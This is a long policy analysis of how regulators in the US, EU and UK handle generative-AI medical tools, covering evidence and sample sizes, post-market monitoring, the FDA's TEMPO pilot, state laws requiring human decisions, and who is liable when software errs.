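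The study of Limbic's agents is good evidence that the system can conduct a competent session, but weak evidence about rare harm or recovery, because participants had one session each and the scale measures how the session went, not whether people got better. If a third of the participants used Limbic's agents and none came to serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm would still be about 4%.

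Unpacked is now on the US market under TEMPO, an FDA pilot that lets selected companies sell devices while they collect evidence for authorisation. Licensed clinicians supervise every patient. The results could therefore show that the supervised service Limbic offers works, but not that it would work without clinicians, however many patients take part.

The required size of these studies is also unsettled. According to Innolitics, the FDA concedes that some designs may be too small for traditional measures of effectiveness, and asks how makers should choose sample sizes. Giese expects prospective studies of interactive devices to need hundreds of participants. If a study of 300 people finds no cases of a given harm, the upper confidence bound on the rate of that harm is still 1%, which might be tolerable for mild skin irritation but not for fatal bleeding.

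### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

Since no affordable study can rule out every rare harm, the FDA asks whether it should sometimes accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring. The law firm WSGR describes three forms of monitoring. A maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after any change to the model. Independent clinicians could review a sample of real cases. Software could monitor for **drift**, a change in performance over time that can occur when, for instance, the patient population changes.

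Innolitics argues most forcefully for accepting less evidence before launch in exchange for monitoring afterward. A study before launch tests one version of the software on one group of patients, and its cost can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything. Monitoring continues as the software and its users change, and it can find failures that nobody thought to test for. Innolitics sells regulatory services to device makers and has lobbied for this exchange since 2024, but its point about rare failures is sound, because 100,000 real cases can reveal failures too rare to appear in a study of 300.

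If clinician review is removed after a small study, errors may harm patients before anyone detects them. Suppose a tool makes errors that seriously harm 0.2% of patients. A study of 300 patients would have a 55% chance of finding no serious harm. If the tool then went on sale with the 10% audit described earlier, an average of ten such errors would occur by the time auditors found the first. A study of 3,000 cases with reviewers in place would find an average of six serious errors before launch, and the reviewers could stop many of them from reaching patients.

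Giving up evidence from testing is much easier to accept for a co-pilot than for an autonomous tool, because a clinician can still catch some of the errors that testing missed. An autonomous tool would have neither that evidence nor a clinician reviewing its outputs.

Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that FDA guidance allows some evidence of effectiveness to come after authorisation, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept it in practice. The new monitoring ideas may also need legal powers that the FDA lacks. Giese expects the agency to require monitoring routinely but can't see how it will enforce this. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, thinks the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates".

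The discussion paper attracted more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want makers to be accountable for a device's safety and performance because makers are best placed to evaluate it. This is true of technical faults, but a maker may never hear that a patient collapsed two weeks after using its product, and it has little commercial reason to look for such cases.

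The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses including device makers, argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that evidence and monitoring should scale with each device's risk, without sharp jumps between categories. It also asks the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would provide enough reliable evidence to support a review. Shadow deployment could reasonably supply much of the evidence for a tool that reads scans, but Giese's objection suggests it would rarely be enough for a chatbot.

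An earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices shows where trading closer monitoring for faster clearance could go wrong. MedTech Dive reports that patients asked for stronger reporting after sale, while device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules instead of adding requirements. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* describes the industry's view that current quality rules already cover monitoring. The American Hospital Association was more open to the trade. It suggested that detailed monitoring plans, with extra controls where needed, could speed up clearance while keeping devices safe, according to 24x7's *AHA urges FDA adopt risk-based oversight AI-enabled medical devices*.

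Those comments predate the current proposal and cover AI devices in general, so companies may take a different view now. But if companies got lighter testing before sale and avoided new duties afterward, patients would have less evidence overall. Accepting less testing in exchange for monitoring after sale makes sense only if the monitoring is a condition of selling the device and someone outside the company can see the results.

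Monitoring at scale will probably rely on AI as well. Limbic used an LLM to score 19,674 conversations from 8,920 users, after comparing its scores with clinicians' ratings from the trial. Clinicians also scored 128 of the real-world transcripts. This is a sensible way to notice a general fall in quality, but it is much less reliable for detecting rare dangers. The FDA asks how it should evaluate such automated supervisors. The same 3/n rule applies to them, so even if the LLM had missed nothing serious in those 128 transcripts, it could still be overlooking a serious problem in about 2% of conversations.

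### Should AI need a licence?

Some researchers want AI to qualify for independent use in roughly the way a doctor does. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published a licensure framework in JAMA in 2026. Wachter and Emanuel both support licensing, although they disagree about whether doctors will end up making AI's results worse. Innolitics reports that the FDA cites the framework as an influence on its own approach. In the FDA's version, benchmarks correspond to exams, clinical confirmation to supervised training, and monitoring to periodic reassessment. The FDA would still be assessing a medical device, using its powers under device law.

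Bressman and colleagues present licensing as an alternative to the FDA's current approval routes. They would require rigorous training before release and supervision during use, according to Awesome Capital's *Should FDA require clinical licensure* (2026), a reposted news article. Bressman says that tools already in wide use are "skirting any actual regulatory oversight". A licence could cover a general-purpose assistant that doesn't fit the FDA's usual practice of assessing products for one defined use.

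The main objection to the approach the FDA has borrowed from Bergman and colleagues is that passing an exam means less for software than for a person. In its comments on the FDA's version, the Chamber of Commerce warns that the word "competency" implies human-like general ability. It would rather test specific tasks, such as recognising when to escalate.

The Chamber has a point, although its members would benefit from narrower tests. A doctor who can adjust a drug for kidney failure can almost certainly tell when a patient has stopped making sense, but an LLM that can do the first might fail at the second. ChatGPT Health, for example, handled strokes reliably but not worsening asthma. Task-by-task testing would miss the asthma problem, however, unless someone thought to test for it. The FDA's ten elements are a compromise between the two approaches, and their value will depend on how many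 awkward cases the tests include.

Bressman's proposal relies more on supervision, so it faces the problem of supervised evidence. A trainee doctor keeps the same habits the day after supervised practice ends, but software can change overnight. A licence would also cover every copy of the software, so a dangerous gap in a licensed model's knowledge can harm patients in every clinic that uses it in the same week. The same gap in one newly qualified doctor harms only the patients she sees, and colleagues may notice it.

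Organised medicine has a different objection to any licence that would let AI practise alone. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) reports that American Medical Association (AMA) delegates voted in June to keep AI under doctors' supervision. That policy could allow a licence for a supervised tool, but not one to practise alone. The AMA hasn't dismissed the idea entirely, since the resolution quoted in Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026) also asks the association to study licensing for autonomous and semi-autonomous AI.

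### Better than whom?

Any test needs a standard for acceptable performance. Innolitics describes two standards that the FDA is considering for open-ended answers, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a "median clinician in practice". According to WSGR, the FDA also asks whether a device should sometimes be compared with what patients would get without it, including a long wait for a specialist or no care at all.

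Whether a tool is judged safe enough can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose 4% of a tool's patients come to harm, compared with 1% of patients treated by the best clinicians, 3% of those treated by an average clinician and 10% of people who get no care. The tool does worse than both the best and the average clinicians, but much better than no care.

Comparing the tool with no care is fair only for people who would otherwise get none. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users have no access to a doctor and the other 700 would see an average one. Without the tool, 30 people in the first group and 21 in the second would come to harm, or 51 in total. If everyone used the tool instead, the total would fall to 40, but 28 of those harmed would be among the 700 who could have seen a doctor, up from 21. If only 100 of the 1,000 lacked a doctor, the tool would raise the total from 37 to 40. At these rates,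 the tool reduces total harm only if more than one user in seven has no access to a doctor.

A company can have a strong case for a tool in a county without doctors but a weak one for the same tool in central Boston. The evidence should come from the kind of place where the company plans to sell the tool.

Requiring a tool to match the best clinicians could keep out tools that would improve on ordinary care. A panel's consensus is also a demanding standard, because several experts discussing a case will usually do better than one busy doctor. Panels are more useful for deciding what the right answer was, so that researchers can score both the tool and ordinary clinicians against it.

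When a tool replaces a doctor's review, the fairest comparison is usually with an average clinician doing the same work under normal conditions. For prescription renewals, that means a doctor who clears refill requests between appointments, using the records normally available and unaware that researchers are watching. If the tool replaces a doctor who already works with AI, it should be compared with the doctor and AI together. WSGR reports that the FDA may test the human–AI team for some devices. The team's results would provide a useful baseline, but they could not replace results from the tool alone.

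Showing that a tool performs as well as the average clinician takes a large study. If the clinician and the tool each make the wrong decision in 3% of cases, researchers would need about 4,600 cases in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the tool is no more than one percentage point worse. They would need about 15,700 in each group to show that the tool has not doubled a 0.1% rate of serious harm.

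Two error rates can be equal even when one set of errors causes more harm. A service therefore also needs a limit on serious harm that applies however the error rates compare, and enough cases to show that the tool stays below that limit.

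## What does the law require, and who is responsible for harm?

Companies don't always have to produce this kind of evidence before patients use a tool. In the United States, the requirement depends first on who reads the output. Software that suggests blood pressure treatments to a doctor may need no FDA review, while software that makes the same suggestions to a patient is legally a medical device.

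### Software that advises professionals

The Cures Act exemption has four conditions, and software must meet all of them. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, interprets them as follows:

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, a lab result or a clinical guideline.
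3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The first condition rules out image-reading tools such as LumineticsCore, regardless of who reviews the results. Whether software meets the condition can also depend on small technical differences. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but a continuous glucose monitor's readings count as a pattern. Software that suggests diabetes treatments to a doctor could therefore be exempt if it uses the laboratory result but count as a device if it uses the monitor's readings.

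For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, how they tested it and which information about the patient is missing. Software for urgent decisions still can't qualify. The FDA would not regulate a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems for a doctor to consider, but it would regulate one that predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours.

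The FDA has become more lenient about software that offers a single recommendation, which its 2022 guidance discouraged. Such software still fails the third condition for exemption, but the FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the January changes as a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without FDA review. Makers no longer have to list poor alternatives alongside the appropriate option, but a doctor who sees only one antibiotic has less reason to consider others.

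The exemption depends on whether a professional could review the advice, not whether anyone does, so a tool could be exempt even if most of its users approve everything without reading it. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing, but it sets no minimum rate at which users must catch errors.

Software that renews lisinopril by itself can't use the exemption, because it replaces the professional's judgment, whatever Utah has agreed with Doctronic.

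### Wellness apps and general chatbots

According to the same guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Many such products still reach the public without FDA review, partly because the agency chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk functions.

Others are sold as wellness products. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* explains that these must avoid claims that imply diagnosis or treatment. Two products from the glucose sensor company Dexcom show how much the claim matters. In 2024 it added a generative AI feature that analyses users' data and gives personalised wellness recommendations. Dexcom told MedTech Dive that this feature did not need an FDA submission. Its newer Glucose Health Program also offers tailored guidance, but is meant to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes,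 which is a medical purpose. Dexcom is offering the programme through an FDA pilot.

General-purpose chatbots are the hardest case. MedTech Dive reports that they don't currently fall under the FDA's purview. But *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) summarises a *JAMA Internal Medicine* viewpoint which argues that general-purpose LLMs used in practice probably meet the definition of a device and remain largely unregulated. Both accounts can be right if MedTech Dive is describing what the FDA does now and the viewpoint is describing what the statute would allow.

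Whether a chatbot is regulated as a medical device depends largely on its intended use. A company can argue that its chatbot provides information and isn't meant to diagnose anyone. This argument is more convincing for a chatbot that also writes poems and computer code than for ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI built for health questions. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots regardless of how companies market them. His proposal fits the risk better, since a wrong insulin dose is just as dangerous when it comes from a product labelled "information". But regulators would need a way to oversee a general-purpose chatbot's health answers without treating the whole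 product as a medical device.

### What the FDA's pilot allows

The pilot that Dexcom joined is TEMPO, which also includes Limbic's therapy service. It covers digital health devices in general, and only some of them use generative AI. According to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the agency may waive more than authorisation before sale. It may also agree not to enforce its rules on investigational devices, informed consent and ethics committee review. In return, companies accept several limits:

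- The device must support outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises, and must not have the potential to pose a serious risk to patients.
- It must address one of a list of conditions, including high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic musculoskeletal pain, depression and anxiety.
- The company may offer it this way only within ACCESS, a new Medicare payment model. To sell it for the same purpose elsewhere, the company needs authorisation.
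- The company must collect data on how the device performs, and the FDA expects it to apply for authorisation eventually.

The FDA expects to select up to about ten companies in each of four clinical areas. MedTech Dive counted four participants after the agency added two mental health companies.

| Company | What its device does |
|---|---|
| Dexcom | Helps screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes, and gives tailored guidance |
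| Cadence | Supports clinicians who manage blood pressure drugs |
| Limbic | Provides therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent |
| SonderMind | Supplements therapy or medication for anxiety and depression through an app |

FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency hasn't yet evaluated the effectiveness of the selected devices for their uses in the pilot, so selection is not a finding that a device works.

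"Clinician-supervised" doesn't mean a clinician approves every output, either. Limbic's clinicians can take over treatment, according to a company statement in City AM, but they can't approve each sentence before the voice agent says it, so they are on the loop. Cadence's software sounds closer to a co-pilot, since Cadence (2026) says it supports clinician-supervised medication management.

### Has the FDA cleared a device that uses an LLM?

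Press accounts conflict on whether the FDA has authorised any device that uses generative AI. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. Yet the FDA has cleared UpDoc, an insulin app whose maker says it talks to patients through an LLM.

The FDA's records don't settle the matter. Its decision summary describes a "Conversation Service" alongside a clinical service but never mentions an LLM, and its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists the app as a drug dose calculator.

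Both accounts could be true if the FDA doesn't count a device as generative AI when a fixed algorithm sets the dose, as in UpDoc. The agency has no public label for devices that contain LLMs or similar models, although AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reports that it will explore ways to tag them. On the public record, the FDA has cleared one device whose maker says it uses an LLM to talk to patients, but there is no sign that it has cleared one in which the LLM decides on treatment.

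The FDA has given "breakthrough" designation to some companies' generative AI tools, including two that draft reports on chest X-rays. This designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA during development, but it isn't permission to sell the device.

### State laws that require a human decision

Several states require a person to make certain health decisions, regardless of the FDA's position on the software. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, and an Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 both cover health insurers. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, covers therapy.

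| Law | What it restricts | What counts as human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| California | Denying, delaying or changing care because it isn't medically necessary | A licensed doctor or other competent professional decides, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and her circumstances |
| Arizona | Denying care because it isn't medically necessary | The insurer's medical director reviews each denial and doesn't rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |
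| Illinois | Offering AI therapy | A licensed professional conducts the therapy, and approves any treatment plan that AI drafts |

The insurance laws are meant to stop insurers from denying claims without proper review. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A doctor can't consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so review at that speed would probably break California's rule. But the law sets no minimum time, and a reviewer who spends two minutes on a file may still accept whatever the software recommended.

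California's ban covers denials, delays and changes, so an insurer that lets software approve care by itself is less likely to violate it. This distinction makes sense for patients, because a wrong denial can leave someone without treatment, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money.

Illinois goes further than requiring approval. Even a licensed therapist may not let AI communicate directly with clients as part of therapy, make therapeutic decisions independently or detect clients' emotions. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000. Limbic's service would appear to break this rule if offered in Illinois, even with a clinician supervising, because the voice agent conducts the sessions. TEMPO relaxes federal device rules but doesn't override state law.

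The Illinois law exempts self-help materials that aren't presented as therapy. A chatbot presented as a companion may therefore be exempt from a ban that stops a supervised service from operating, even if users tell both the same things.

### Human oversight in Europe and the UK

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This resembles the conditions that van de Sande and colleagues set for meaningful review.

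Under Article 14, oversight should match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The article doesn't require a clinician to approve every case. Lawmakers did explicitly require approval of individual results for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. At least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Regular audits and a working stop button might therefore be enough for a tool like ChestLink, which reports only the clearest X-rays. They would not suit software that orders a thrombolytic for a stroke patient, because an audit would come too late to reverse the drug. Effective oversight of that software probably does mean approval in advance.

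AI medical devices count as high-risk under the Act if device law already requires an outside body to assess them, as it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Their makers must then satisfy both laws but can combine the paperwork and the assessment. EU device law doesn't generally require a clinician to approve each output either, which is why ChestLink could be certified to report without clinician review.

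These duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), from The National Law Review, a July amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for a list of specific uses that includes emergency patient triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 14 would not apply to them directly.

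EU data protection law restricts significant decisions that software makes alone. In 2023 the EU's highest court considered a credit score that a company calculated automatically and sold to lenders. It ruled that the score could itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a doctor's signature may not count as human involvement if the doctor signs whatever the software recommends.

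The UK has no equivalent of Article 14. Its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, assesses medical software according to its intended purpose, and the NHS adds its own conditions, as it has for DERM. If a decision relies on health data and is made without "meaningful human involvement", UK data law usually requires the organisation to have the patient's explicit consent or a specific legal basis.

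### One error, three arrangements

Suppose a patient taking the blood thinner apixaban tells a prescription-renewal tool that her stools have turned black, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. The software misses the warning and recommends another 90-day supply. She keeps taking the drug and bleeds badly. Under US law, whom she can sue depends on who, if anyone, handled the recommendation before it reached her, although courts have decided few such cases.

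If a doctor approved the renewal, the patient would have to show that a reasonably careful doctor would have stopped it and that stopping it would have prevented the harm. Since the black stools were recorded in the file, the doctor would struggle to defend the approval by blaming the software. If the doctor is an employee, the employer is normally liable too.

The developer is harder to hold liable. When patients get a drug or device through a doctor, many courts hold that the maker meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, a rule called the learned intermediary doctrine. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) describes doctors as in a "no-win" position, accountable for AI-assisted decisions they may not fully understand. The doctor here would have a better defence if the software had left the black stools out of its summary.

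**A hospital let the tool act alone.** No doctor made this decision, so the patient may have no doctor to sue. A hospital is liable for its employees' negligence, but software isn't an employee. She would have to argue that the hospital itself was careless, perhaps because it never tested the tool on patients with bleeding or ignored similar errors found in its audits. If the hospital chose and monitored the tool properly, she could lose this claim even though a doctor who made the same mistake would have been negligent.

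Her other option is to claim that the product was defective. She might argue that a hard stop for black stools would have been cheap and prevented the injury. The developer would find it harder to blame a doctor, because none was involved.

How the FDA authorizes a tool could also affect an injured patient's claim against its maker. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that full premarket approval, the process for high-risk devices, blocks most state-law claims about a device's design or warnings. The quicker clearance that UpDoc received generally doesn't block them. If adding autonomy moves a tool into the high-risk class, the FDA will examine it more closely, but injured patients may lose their best claim against the maker.

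When a patient uses an app at home, the developer is the main legal target. Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?* gives the example of Raine v. OpenAI, a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT's harmful content contributed to the death of Adam Raine. The legal focus is on the product because no doctor was involved.

The developer might reply that its answers aren't a "product", that it told users to see a doctor, or that the patient should have recognised an emergency. It might also rely on its terms of service, as Doctronic could have done under its original terms. Even if the patient wins, a small company may not have the money to pay her.

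Patients in the EU will soon find it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by software. A revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A patient will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can presume a defect in some cases where it is too technically complex for the patient to prove.

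### Who should answer for the errors?

Doctors' groups argue that too much responsibility falls on clinicians. In 2024 Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the AMA, objected to a federal rule against discrimination in health care. Law360 quotes him as saying that if an algorithm leads to discrimination, "solely the clinician" is liable. He overstated this, because the rule also applies to hospitals and insurers that receive federal funds. But he was right that the rule placed duties on those who use an algorithm, not on its developer.

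Vaidya reported that provider groups demanded that developers be accountable for generative AI devices. Hospitals and medical groups had made a similar demand in an earlier consultation that MedTech Dive covered, telling the FDA that manufacturers should be responsible for monitoring. The FDA can require makers to test and monitor their products, but it can't decide who pays an injured patient, which is mostly a matter for state law and the courts.

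RAPS reports that AdvaMed, the main lobby group for device makers, thinks the FDA already has enough power to regulate generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market. Another industry group, MDMA, argued that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, may not need monitoring after sale. This is unconvincing for a tool that acts alone, because the patients can change even if the model doesn't.

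The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It also wants clinician oversight to be central to the FDA's framework. Such oversight may protect patients, but it also means a clinician can be blamed if a tool causes harm.

The developers' best argument is that they don't control how customers use their products. A hospital might switch off a warning, connect the wrong medical records or use a tool on children when the developer tested it only on adults. It would be unfair to make the developer pay for those errors, but that argument doesn't excuse the apixaban error, which came from the software itself.

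A more general objection to liability is its cost. Suppose one renewal in 100,000 causes a serious injury, and compensation averages $400,000. Paying for every injury would cost the company $4 per renewal, which is as much as Doctronic charges, so liability could double the price or close the service. But if the company doesn't pay, patients or their insurers bear the same expense. A company that does pay also saves $2 per renewal if it halves the number of injuries, which gives it a reason to find the errors that reviewers miss.

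Price would stop relying on individual clinicians as the final safeguard, because giving physicians the final responsibility "poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology and practice". Where a tool still has a reviewer, he wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians a clear and limited role, with training and continuing support, according to The Regulatory Review. In the apixaban case, a hospital might ask the doctor to check only for bleeding, kidney problems and new drugs, rather than vouch for the whole recommendation.

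The low rates at which reviewers caught errors in experiments and the cost of careful review support Price's longer-term proposal to test tools with minimal oversight by clinicians. Such tests would also help patients in places where the promised reviewer is overworked or doesn't exist.

Testing and spot checks would prevent some errors, but they wouldn't compensate the patient who bled. If no clinician is responsible for her case, the law needs to make someone else responsible, and that party needs enough money or insurance to pay her. The maker of LumineticsCore carries malpractice insurance for this reason, and states could require the same of any company whose software treats patients by itself.
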